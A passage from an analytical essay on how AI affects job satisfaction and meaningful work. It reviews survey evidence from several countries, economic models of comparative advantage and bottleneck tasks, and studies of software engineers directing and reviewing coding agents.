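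Achievementists can still worry about machines that people do use. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) examines John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's argument that automation threatens meaningful work by leaving people fewer chances to achieve anything in their jobs. A student whose adviser expects her to get her proofs from AI has fewer achievements of her own. But that loss depends on how the university uses AI, so the university could prevent it. The loss Gans describes would begin as soon as the machine exists, so the university could not prevent it.

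The two accounts also differ on whether the mathematicians will recover. If credit is what matters, they could come to value their own proofs again once the shock has passed, much as people kept playing chess after computers became unbeatable. One respondent expected this and described colleagues as grieving. If making a difference is what matters, the feeling should last as long as machines can do the work. Repeating the survey in a few years could test this, but the responses were anonymous, so individuals can't be tracked, and many of the unhappiest respondents may have left mathematics by then. A better average could mean that people had recovered, or only that those who hadn't had left.

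## Why national surveys show little change in job satisfaction

Research mathematicians are a tiny and unusual part of the workforce. If AI were making ordinary jobs worse, this should eventually appear in large surveys that cover every occupation. So far there is little sign of it, and job satisfaction in the United States has reached a record high.

### Finland, Germany and Australia

The most informative of these studies, *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026), used a 2023 survey of 5,742 employees by Finland's national statistics office. Employees reported whether their workplace used AI and whether they were personally involved with it. They also rated their job satisfaction from 1 to 5 and responded to three statements about engagement, such as "I am enthusiastic about my work".

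AI users were more satisfied than people whose workplaces had no AI. But they were also better educated and more likely to be managers or professionals, so Bryson and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, including health and remote work. The table shows how far AI users scored above or below the other group.

| What the researchers adjusted for | Job satisfaction | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
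| Nothing | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| Worker, job and workplace | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| The same, plus chances to develop, relations with colleagues and support from managers | −0.04 | 0.00 |

After the first adjustment, the difference in satisfaction is too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error runs from about −0.04 to +0.14 points, so AI users were very unlikely to be much less satisfied than similar people without AI. The difference in engagement is more reliable, but it disappears in the last row, perhaps because employers with supportive managers are quicker to introduce AI. AI may also give people more chances to develop, in which case the last adjustment removes a real benefit. A survey taken at one time isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

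The most engaged employees were the 1.7 percent, only 99 people, who fully agreed that AI was essential to their work. They scored 0.31 higher than non-users, more than a third of a standard deviation, and still scored 0.16 higher after the last adjustment.

The averages also hide a split among AI users. Users who saw no threat of technology replacing them were slightly more satisfied (by 0.08 points) than unworried people in workplaces without AI, while users who did see a threat were 0.20 points less satisfied. Because only about 15 percent of users felt threatened, the average for all users barely changed.

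*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) followed the same people in Germany up to 2020. It compared workers in occupations with high and low AI exposure and found little effect on well-being. The workers' health may even have improved, which *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) links to less physical strain. However, people who said they worked directly with AI had slightly lower well-being.

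The German result has also changed between versions. The first version, which the labour economics network IZA featured in 2023, reported that workers exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives. Because the result depends so much on how researchers define exposure, any effect is probably small.

Duran-Vanegas and Tuda (2025), in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labour Market Outcomes and Well-Being*, applied the German approach to Australian data from 2001 to 2022. After 2016, workers in the half of occupations more exposed to AI became less satisfied with their hours (by 0.06 standard deviations) and their job security (by 0.03) relative to other workers. They also reported more freedom in how they did their work, but this may have had little to do with AI, since in the year-by-year results it was statistically significant only in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

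The Australian paper's abstract reports a fall in overall job satisfaction, but its conclusion reports no significant effect. The abstract of the 2026 version, *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labor Market Outcomes and Worker Well-Being*, no longer mentions a fall.

### Studies that report benefits

Nakavachara's own results look much more favourable to AI. They come from an early 2022 survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, and about 17 percent of the workers were in the United States. Among people whose companies had adopted AI, those who used it themselves were 21 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to say that it had increased enjoyment of the job.

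But the two groups answered different questions. Users said how AI had changed their own enjoyment, while non-users said how it had changed that of workers in their company. Non-users may well not know how AI has affected their colleagues' enjoyment, and Nakavachara counted "don't know" in the same category as "no effect" and "worsened". The 21-point difference could therefore be partly due to non-users knowing less about AI's effects.

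The Conference Board, a business research group, reports in Fortune (2026) that nearly 69 percent of American workers were satisfied with their jobs, the highest share since it began tracking in 1987. Nearly 40 percent said AI had improved their satisfaction. Users of advanced AI tools were more satisfied than other employees, but they may have had better jobs to begin with, as AI users in Finland did.

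ADP Research, which has collected monthly data on AI use since October 2024, found a more mixed pattern among more than 30,000 American workers. People who used AI daily or almost daily were the most engaged and motivated, but they also felt less connected to colleagues and were more at risk of quitting. A question about overall satisfaction could easily miss this because the good and the bad may cancel out.

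South Korean workers seem to have benefited from generative AI mostly by getting more rest. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a survey of 5,512 workers from May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it reduced their working time by 3.8 percent on average, although about half saved almost no time. Workers who saved more time spent more of the working day on leisure and did not produce more.

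The Korean workers also rated how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to +5. Ratings were 0.039 points higher for each additional percent of time saved. At that rate, the average saving of 3.8 percent corresponds to only about 0.15 points, while a saving of 20 percent corresponds to about 0.8.

### A benefit that seemed to fade

None of these surveys assigned AI to people at random. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) describes a writing experiment that gave a random half of its participants access to ChatGPT. The paper's final version covers 453 professionals.

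Access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction by 0.47 standard deviations, but the gain had disappeared after two weeks and had not returned after two months. Most people who used it submitted its text with few or no changes, like the copiers in Lee and colleagues' study.

The follow-up surveys are a poor test of whether people get used to AI. By then the participants were back in their ordinary jobs, where ChatGPT was optional. After two weeks, 34 percent of those who had received access had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18 percent of the others. With a 16-point gap in use, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations even if every user still got the full benefit, which is too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. The difference may have vanished mainly because most participants weren't using ChatGPT at work.

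### The claim about 82 percent of scientists

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to provide the missing evidence of a large fall in satisfaction at a real workplace. It claimed that an AI tool had made researchers at an American company far more productive, but that 82 percent of them had become less satisfied with their work. According to Futurism, outlets including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper.

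MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025. Its statement, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), says that people had raised concerns about the integrity of the research and that a confidential internal review concluded the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* describes the supposed company as having more than 1,000 researchers.

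People still repeat the 82 percent figure, perhaps because it fits the idea that AI takes over the creative part of a job. The figure should be disregarded, because the paper provides no evidence that scientists are either happy or unhappy with AI.

### Why the surveys and experiments differ

National surveys show little change in job satisfaction, even though several experiments found that AI made a task feel less meaningful. Probably the most important reason is that people spent too little time using AI for it to change how they felt about their whole job. Only 9 percent of Finnish employees used it at all in 2023.

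Even where more people use AI, its effect on the whole job is small because they use it for a small share of their working hours. In early 2026, American users spent about 12 percent of their working hours using AI. Suppose each of those hours became 10 percent less meaningful, roughly the loss from copying in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and the other hours stayed the same. The job would become 1.2 percent less meaningful overall, a change too small for most surveys to detect.

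If this explanation is right, effects should grow with use. The Korean figures on time saved fit that prediction. So does the finding by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues that fear of losing one's job rose with weekly hours of AI use, especially among people who used AI for core tasks such as programming. Bryson and colleagues describe studies in which satisfaction peaked at moderate levels of AI exposure or adoption. Some of those studies relied on Glassdoor, a website where people choose to review their employers, so very happy and very unhappy workers may be overrepresented.

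In Finland, the heaviest AI users were more engaged than anyone else and no less satisfied, which is evidence to the contrary. Researchers could learn more by asking people how many hours they use AI and for which tasks, then following them as those hours increase.

The age of the data also matters. The German data end in 2020, the Australian data in 2022 and the Finnish data in 2023, and Noy and Zhang's participants used GPT-3.5. None of these studies covers AI agents that can do a day of skilled work. The Korean and Conference Board surveys are more recent and still show no general decline, so old data can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the Finnish survey with Bryson and colleagues' questions would be a good test because the results could be compared directly with those from 2023. The last two surveys were five years apart, however, so the next may not come soon.

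People who choose to use AI also differ from people who don't. In Finland, adjusting for the kind of worker and job removed about 60 percent of the difference in satisfaction between the two groups. In South Korea, people who were more motivated to work were more likely to adopt AI. An enthusiastic copywriter who tries every new tool will probably report high satisfaction with or without AI.

There is a little evidence about people who had less choice. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* covers more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries and finds slightly lower life satisfaction among those more exposed to a mixture of AI systems, software that allocates work and automated tracking. Employers often impose such software, but the study can't show that the lack of choice caused the lower satisfaction. A better test would introduce AI to randomly chosen teams, as the European technology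 services firm did with its assistant, and measure satisfaction for a year or more.

Surveys of employees also leave out anyone who has quit or lost their job. If AI drove out the unhappiest workers, average satisfaction could rise even though people had suffered. This is possible because ADP Research found that daily AI users are more at risk of quitting, but workers at risk of quitting may not quit. In Finland, employees who feared in 2018 that technology would replace them were no more likely than other employees to change occupation, start studying or leave employment over the next five years, except that more of them were unemployed in 2020. This is evidence against large numbers of workers leaving, though it doesn't cover people who moved to another employer in the same occupation. Researchers could settle the matter by interviewing workers before their employer adopts AI and continuing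 to interview those who leave.

People could plausibly adapt to AI, because they get used to many changes at work and the loss of autonomy that came with robots seems to have faded by 2021. But given the problem with Noy and Zhang's follow-ups, there is no good evidence yet that they do. To test this, researchers would have to keep one group using AI for months and ask them the same questions throughout.

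Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's strong safety net and high level of trust soften the effects of AI. Losing a job is less frightening where benefits are generous. But they studied only one country, so they couldn't compare strong safety nets with weak ones, and the record satisfaction in the United States suggests that job satisfaction can hold up without generous benefits. Asking the same questions in countries with different unemployment benefits would help test the explanation, though such countries also differ in many other ways.

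The remaining explanation is that satisfaction is the wrong measure. In Lee and colleagues' study, the copiers enjoyed the task more but found it less meaningful. Korean workers who used their saved time to rest had good reason to be more satisfied, whether or not their remaining work was worth doing. In Finland, measures of engagement and satisfaction produced different results for the same people, although engagement is closer to energy than to meaning.

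This explanation has good support and would be fairly easy to test. The European Working Conditions Survey, which Nikolova and Cnossen used, has already included questions about useful work and work well done. Adding a question about hours of AI use would show whether meaningfulness falls with AI use even when satisfaction doesn't.

### What Americans expect

Expectations are much more pessimistic than these reports of experience. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, presents a survey of American adults that the centre published in October. In the survey, 62 percent said they expect most available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling.

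| What people expect or agree with | All adults | Recent AI users |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 83% | 80% |
| Most jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle | 68% | 65% |
| If AI makes work less meaningful, people will lose purpose and dignity | 65% | 61% |
| AI will make it easier to flourish within five years | 26% | 30% |
| AI will make it harder to flourish within five years | 34% | 30% |

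AI users are only slightly less pessimistic than adults overall. The gap between users and non-users must be somewhat larger than the table shows, since the figures for all adults include the users. The third question is conditional, so people who agreed with it don't necessarily expect their work to lose meaning.

NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports similar results from a June poll of 1,533 workers that Ipsos ran for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. Only 6 percent thought workers would benefit most from AI, while 51 percent thought the benefits would go only or mostly to owners and executives.

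People can be satisfied with their jobs today and still expect AI to make work worse. The Elon questions were mostly about jobs in general several years from now, while satisfaction surveys are about the respondent's current job. Two-thirds of workers in the Elon survey were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. Half were highly confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job, but only 40 percent had the same confidence that they could control their career path.

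Such expectations could lower satisfaction before AI changes anyone's tasks. In Finland, people who felt that technology threatened their work were less satisfied even in workplaces that didn't use AI. But only about 8 percent of Finnish employees felt threatened in 2023, the same share as in 2018. In the United States, the next survey may be more useful if it measured how many of the 83 percent who expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates also expect to lose their own.

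## Which human tasks remain in demand

Even if AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, as most Americans expect, employers will still have reasons to pay some people. A person may cost less than AI for a task that AI does better, or may be needed for the one part of a job that AI can't do well enough. Customers may also want a person to do the work. But in any of these cases, the worker may find the work pointless.

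### Comparative advantage and the cost of computing

Suppose the copywriter's agency rents a computer whose AI can write 20 slogans or handle two client calls in an hour, while she can write one slogan or handle one call. The AI is faster at both, but the agency should still put her on the phone. Each call she takes means she writes one fewer slogan, but it frees the computer for half an hour, long enough to write ten.

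This is comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention a common version in which people are like ants next to AI. Trading with ants could still be worthwhile, because even a far more capable being has other uses for its time. The argument depends on computing power being scarce. If the agency could rent a second computer for almost nothing, it would lose almost nothing by letting AI take the calls.

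The rent therefore limits her pay. At a rent of €60 an hour, the AI handles a call for €30, so the agency has no reason to pay her more than €30 an hour if she takes an hour to handle one equally well.

| Rent for the computer, per hour | Limit on her hourly pay for calls | Limit on her hourly pay for slogans |
|---|---|---|
| €60 | €30 | €3 |
| €20 | €10 | €1 |
| €6 | €3 | €0.30 |

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives the general rule:

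Highest lasting wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do an hour of her work

She does best by taking the calls, the task for which AI needs the most computing power. Her wage can be above the limit until AI can do that task, and then it falls to the limit.

Better software lowers the limit too. If a new model handles four calls an hour instead of two, the limit at a rent of €60 drops from €30 to €15. Wages in Restrepo's model stay above zero partly because he assumes the computing power needed for each task eventually stops falling.

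A drop from €30 to €3 need not make her poorer, because cheap computing also lowers the price of whatever AI produces. Restrepo argues that workers as a group could buy at least as much with their wages as they could in a world without AI, since they could set up an AI-free zone and produce things as they did before. This assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and data centre operators might outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources.

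He also compares the future with a world without any computing power. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would necessarily gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that the move could be slow, citing a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A chatbot subscription is probably easier to introduce than a camera system, so the limit may apply to copywriters sooner.

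### Bottleneck tasks

When AI can do most but not all of a job, the tasks left to people can become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the whole. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step, and a small example shows how it works. The copywriter divides an eight-hour day equally between research, ideas, writing and talking to the client. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is:

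2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

Then AI does the research and writing as well as she did, which leaves her four hours for each of the other tasks:

2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64

Her output quadruples because she can concentrate on fewer tasks. Even if the AI did its two tasks only half as well as she had, output would stay at 16 (1 × 1 × 4 × 4).

The size of the gain depends on the assumption that twice the time produces twice the quality. If the extra hours made her ideas and client meetings only 20 percent better, output would rise to about 23, a gain of 44 percent.

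Higher output usually raises a worker's pay, but an employer may need fewer workers. If each copywriter at an agency produces four times as much and clients want only twice as much, the agency needs half as many copywriters. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI did 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. Gans agrees that this could happen, but in law, for example, there might instead be less work and fewer lawyers needed to do it.

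The protection can also end suddenly. Imas points out that an employer who automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still needs her for the other 19, but automating the last remaining task saves her whole wage. Employers therefore have the most to gain from automating that last task. So Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job consists mostly of one task, than about management consultants, even though AI can help with more of a consultant's tasks.

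Bottlenecks matter for whole economies too. Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that even infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise economic output by only about 2 percent, because everything else would be as slow as before, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk about their research. This is a good reason to expect demand for the other tasks, but we can't infer from it how long people will be the ones doing them.

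### How much skill the remaining tasks need

A bottleneck may require expert judgement or be something almost anyone could do. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that the difference greatly affects pay. They compare two American occupations that both seemed likely to disappear when computers arrived.

| Occupation | What computers took over | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
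| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking and pricing calculations | −13% | +175% |

Accounting clerks kept the difficult part of their job, so fewer people qualified for it, and those who qualified earned more. Inventory clerks kept the counting and stocking, which many more people could do.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in each task's description was. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent, and employment tended to fall.

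They assume that people still do some of the work and that pay depends on how many others could do it. Demand must also have mattered. The growth of online shopping, for example, probably created many inventory jobs, however much skill they required.

A copywriter's pay should rise if AI takes over her timesheets and invoices, because her remaining work requires more expertise, but fall if AI takes over the writing, because more people can do what remains. The same software could help her and harm a trainee, because a task that is routine for her may be the most skilled work he can do.

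Work can be plentiful and still be bad. Autor and Thompson quote an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse in 2013 who said, "we don't think for ourselves", yet such warehouses would count as a success if economists looked only at the number of jobs.

New kinds of work may appear. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson expect AI to create new expertise too, although the people who benefit are typically not those whose skills have lost their value. The history is encouraging, but new work will continue to employ people only if they can learn it before AI does it better and more cheaply. Autor and Thompson also take seriously a scenario in which human labour loses all its scarcity value.

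### Work that people want a person to do

The cost of computing limits a human wage only if AI can provide what the customer wants. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to watch human struggle and achievement, so a faster robot would not be a substitute for a sprinter.

Restrepo thinks enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human in most services. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Many people might not, but his argument works only if patients want to get better and don't care who helps them.

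In some settings a customer may care whether a person does the work, and in others the same customer may not. EIG (2026), a podcast transcript, notes that live pianists are much easier to find than self-playing pianos, but that many hotels and restaurants play recorded music. Pianists' jobs depend on how many customers want to watch someone play.

### When AI can do all essential work

Restrepo's main question is what happens to workers if AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes between essential work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably essential, while crafts, hospitality and literature may be supplementary. (Restrepo calls essential work "bottleneck" work, but he means a bottleneck in the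 whole economy rather than in one job.)

In his model, AI ends up doing every kind of essential work, though people may do some of it too. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which would have people specialise in the work that would take AI away from the most valuable alternatives. But if AI left all energy production to people, the supply of energy would stay the same while everything else grew, so it would soon be worth using computers to produce energy as well.

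Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because people's wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile. A potter, for example, could keep her job, but she would earn less than it would cost to replace her with AI.

Because the cost of computing limits wages while output grows with the supply of computing power, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Autor and Thompson put that share at roughly 60 percent in today's industrialised countries. If total income grew from 100 to 1,000 and wages grew from 60 to 80, workers would be richer but their share would fall to 8 percent. Wages and labour's share have moved in opposite directions before. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

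Restrepo's figures suggest the limit could be far off. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. But AI may need far less computing power than a whole brain to write a slogan or check an invoice, in which case labour's share could fall much sooner.

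*O-Ring Automation* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post about Gans and Goldfarb's paper, argues, contrary to Restrepo, that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. The two models don't really conflict, because Gans and Goldfarb's result on rising labour income applies to partial automation, while Restrepo assumes that AI can do everything.

That assumption is the most important one in Restrepo's model. If some essential work has to come from a person, its price will keep rising as the economy grows, and so will the wages of the people who do it. Thompson and colleagues also note that as people get richer, their spending shifts towards things such as healthcare, education and entertainment, which the model leaves out. If people want human nurses, teachers and performers, labour could keep a substantial share of income.

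Restrepo hopes that hospitality and live performance will continue to offer "familiar and meaningful work". But he thinks people would lose the sense that others depend on them. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model hardly anyone would notice. The potter would then be much like the hospital translator in Gans, who kept her job but no longer made a difference.

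### Whether AI takes the enjoyable tasks

Potters and performers are a small part of the workforce. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what AI might leave to everyone else. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, using 33 questions such as whether a task called for new ideas, made them happy or helped them build relationships.

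The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, role-play workers in 512 occupations and rate 10,131 tasks. They used a patent-based index to identify tasks that AI was likely to affect, and compared 3,179 computer tasks with high exposure to 2,349 with low exposure.

Seven of the 33 qualities differed between the two groups by at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale, the researchers' threshold. Exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. An art director's first layouts were among the exposed tasks, and counselling students about personal and academic problems was among the less exposed.

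If this is right, AI threatens autonomy more than relatedness. The copywriter might lose the chance to work out ideas in her own way, but keep meeting clients to persuade them. Her job could still be meaningful, since relatedness had the strongest link with meaningfulness in the European survey. However, getting support from colleagues is different from keeping a difficult client happy.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o, a language model, produced nearly all the ratings. Its ratings of tasks such as laying out a magazine or counselling a student aren't based on experience, and may reflect what people generally say about such work rather than how it feels to do it every week.

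Ranjit and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on average, hardly more than workers' ratings differed from each other. Adding its ratings to the workers' also raised a measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, the measure still rose almost three quarters as much.

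In the most useful check, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the human ratings. The results agreed on six of the seven qualities, including happiness and freedom, but not on creativity. The finding that AI threatens creative tasks therefore depends on GPT-4o's ratings, while the findings on happiness, freedom and social contact have some support from people who do the work. That support is limited because the researchers chose the 171 tasks partly for their exposure to AI, which left fewer unexposed tasks for comparison.

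Exposure also includes tasks that AI would only speed up. An art director who gets ten rough layouts in a minute may have more freedom to pursue the one she likes. The study shows which tasks AI could change, and those changes could make the tasks better or worse.

### Pointless tasks that workers would hand over

People don't want AI to take over everything it can do. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) measured how pointless workers found each task, using five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". Workers also said how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do it completely.

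The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it. When a task's pointlessness rating was one standard deviation higher, their desire for AI to do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less human help with such tasks. They tended to find processing loan applications pointless and planning fundraising events worthwhile.

All of these ratings came from people, which is an advantage over the larger analysis. But the study also had 202 workers and 171 tasks, selected in the same way, so it appears to use the same survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

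The question about handing over tasks also didn't mention pay or jobs. A loan officer may be glad to stop processing applications if she can spend the time advising customers, but not if the bank then dismisses her. A task can also matter even if it seems pointless to the person doing it. One nurse found recording patients' vital signs less meaningful than interpreting diagnostic tests, but someone still has to record the vital signs.

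### Why employers may choose different tasks

A copywriter at an agency would like AI to do her timesheets, which take an hour a week. She enjoys drafting, which takes fifteen hours a week. If she costs the agency €40 an hour, automating the timesheets saves €40 a week and automating the drafting saves €600. If the software for either task costs €100 a week, the agency will automate the drafting and leave her the timesheets.

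Her preferences would affect this choice if the agency paid her separately for each task. She might ask €30 an hour for drafting and €60 for timesheets, and the agency would have less to gain from automating the work she likes. But most jobs pay one wage for all tasks, so an hour of drafting costs the agency the same as an hour of timesheets. It may notice her preferences only when she resigns or asks for a raise.

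Employers may have a particular reason to automate work that people value. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that automation targets tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. The higher pay makes these tasks attractive to workers and expensive for employers, although it doesn't make them meaningful.

Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, describes another motive for automating a task. An employer who pays by the hour can require a minimum amount of time on each task, but can't stop workers from adding unpaid time to the tasks they enjoy. If a copywriter spends longer polishing headlines than the agency wants, the agency can prevent this by automating the headlines. In the model, paying a suitable salary for the whole set of tasks removes the problem. The result is theoretical and doesn't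 show how often employers act on this motive.

She may also lose a task she enjoys because AI does the steps before and after it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show that when AI carries out several steps in a row, comparative advantage can fail to predict who does each one. If AI does the research and the drafting, the agency may let it choose the idea in between, even if she would choose better, because stopping to involve her takes time. They also find that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

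Employers and workers can still want the same tasks automated. Processing loan applications takes many paid hours, and the people who do it tend to find it pointless, so a bank has a good reason to automate it and its staff would gladly give it up. Cheaper software will also make smaller chores worth automating. If the software for the timesheets cost €20 a week, the agency would buy that too, but it would have no reason to let the copywriter go back to drafting.

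## Directing and checking AI agents

If the agency automates the copywriter's drafting, someone still has to direct the AI, evaluate its output and correct its errors. People often suggest this supervisory work as the new role for office workers whose old tasks AI has taken over. Software engineers already do a lot of it, so their experience is probably the best guide to what it would be like for the copywriter.

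### An engineer's day with coding agents

Suppose an engineer at a travel company has to build a feature that lets customers cancel part of a booking. She would once have spent most of a week writing the code, but now she hands the job to AI agents. In Engineering Enablement's *The AI-native developer*, the most practised developers run several agents at once. One defines the tests, another writes the code and a third looks for security problems.

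She begins by setting the goal. For example, she has to decide whether a customer who cancels one night of three keeps the discount for a three-night stay. She talks to the finance team first, so the work gives her a real say and some contact with colleagues, unless a manager has already settled everything. Setting the goal also takes skill, because agents often get it wrong. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent), while 34 percent stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

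Next she divides the work. Splitting a problem into parts that fit together is one of the harder skills in programming, so this step should give her a sense of competence. But agents can do some of it too. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), 48 programmers rated the same 26 statements for work with and without AI. They reported breaking problems down less when they used it. Still, only 34 percent of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave agents a lot of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53 percent for testing.

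The agents stop to ask the developer for permission to run a command or open a file. These requests give developers little say over the work if they approve them routinely, and 64 percent of the developers often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower among people who reviewed the finished code carefully (61 percent) than among people who didn't (67 percent).

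Then she reviews the code, which draws on her knowledge. Of the developers, 59 percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. She could learn from reviewing it if she had the time. But half of the developers sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In this they resemble the copiers in Lee and colleagues' experiment more than the collaborators.

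Correcting errors is closest to her old job, as long as she does it herself. She finds out why the refund is a euro short, changes a line and sees the test pass. If she tells the agent to try again instead, she gets the right refund but may not learn what was wrong.

Finally, she answers for the result. Hackman and Oldham expected responsibility to come from autonomy, but she has the responsibility with less autonomy. Of the developers, 46 percent worried about having to answer for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) quote a participant at a Danish software company who said that AI lightens the load but "increases the anxiety of doing something wrong".

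She can do all of this without speaking to anyone except the finance team. Mali and colleagues found that programmers talked less with their peers about technical problems when they used AI.

### Before and after the arrival of agents

For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five people answered both times. In the second survey, 82 percent of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2 percent said they spent more. In both surveys, 84 percent felt AI had made them more productive.

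The engineers also rated how AI affected three aspects of their experience, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning no change. The table shows the averages for those who answered twice.

| Aspect of the work | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and quality of feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 |
| Flow (working with unbroken concentration) | 3.54 | 3.36 |

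Vella and Blincoe describe this as a paradox: engineers stay productive while their experience of the work gets worse. The averages support only a mild version of this claim. Average ratings for flow and mental effort both stayed above 3, so engineers still thought AI improved them, but by less than before, and both declines could be due to chance. The share of engineers who thought AI had made at least one of the three aspects of their experience worse rose from 14 to 27 percent, which is a clearer warning. Most of that group complained about flow.

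It is less clear where the saved time went. Engineers reported spending only slightly more time reviewing code than before, and less time testing it. Vella and Blincoe suspect that engineers don't think of judging suggestions as review when they do it while writing code. They coined the term "supervisory engineering work" for this unreported activity, based mainly on what engineers wrote in their own words.

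The survey left out anyone who had tried AI and stopped using it. It also predates the agents of 2026. The most popular tools were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which mostly helped engineers with code they were still putting together themselves.

Developers who use agents seem both happier and more tired. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent said agents reduced their workload and 72 percent said they made coding more enjoyable, but 63 percent found at least five out of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. About a quarter agreed that agents had both made coding more enjoyable and reduced their satisfaction with the work. These answers are compatible, since a developer can enjoy watching a feature appear in an hour and still feel at the end of the week that she hasn't made anything.

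These figures come from people who were still using agents, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing bots, duplicates and rushed answers. The figures therefore represent keen users reasonably well, but not everyone whose employer has told them to use agents.

The programmers Mali and colleagues studied reported less deep focus with AI, less control over the code and its design, and more switching between tasks. The differences were larger among the 34 who had programmed for at least five years. Experienced programmers may have lost more, or they may remember the old way of working too fondly. Most of the less experienced group had programmed without AI for two years at most, so they had little to compare AI-assisted work with.

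### Why testers mind less than engineers

Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people at the Danish company a year after it began introducing AI. The table shows how many people in each role described each problem at least once.

| Role | Less meaning or satisfaction | Disrupted professional identity | Anxiety about answering for AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
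| Software architects (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Testers (3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Senior managers (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
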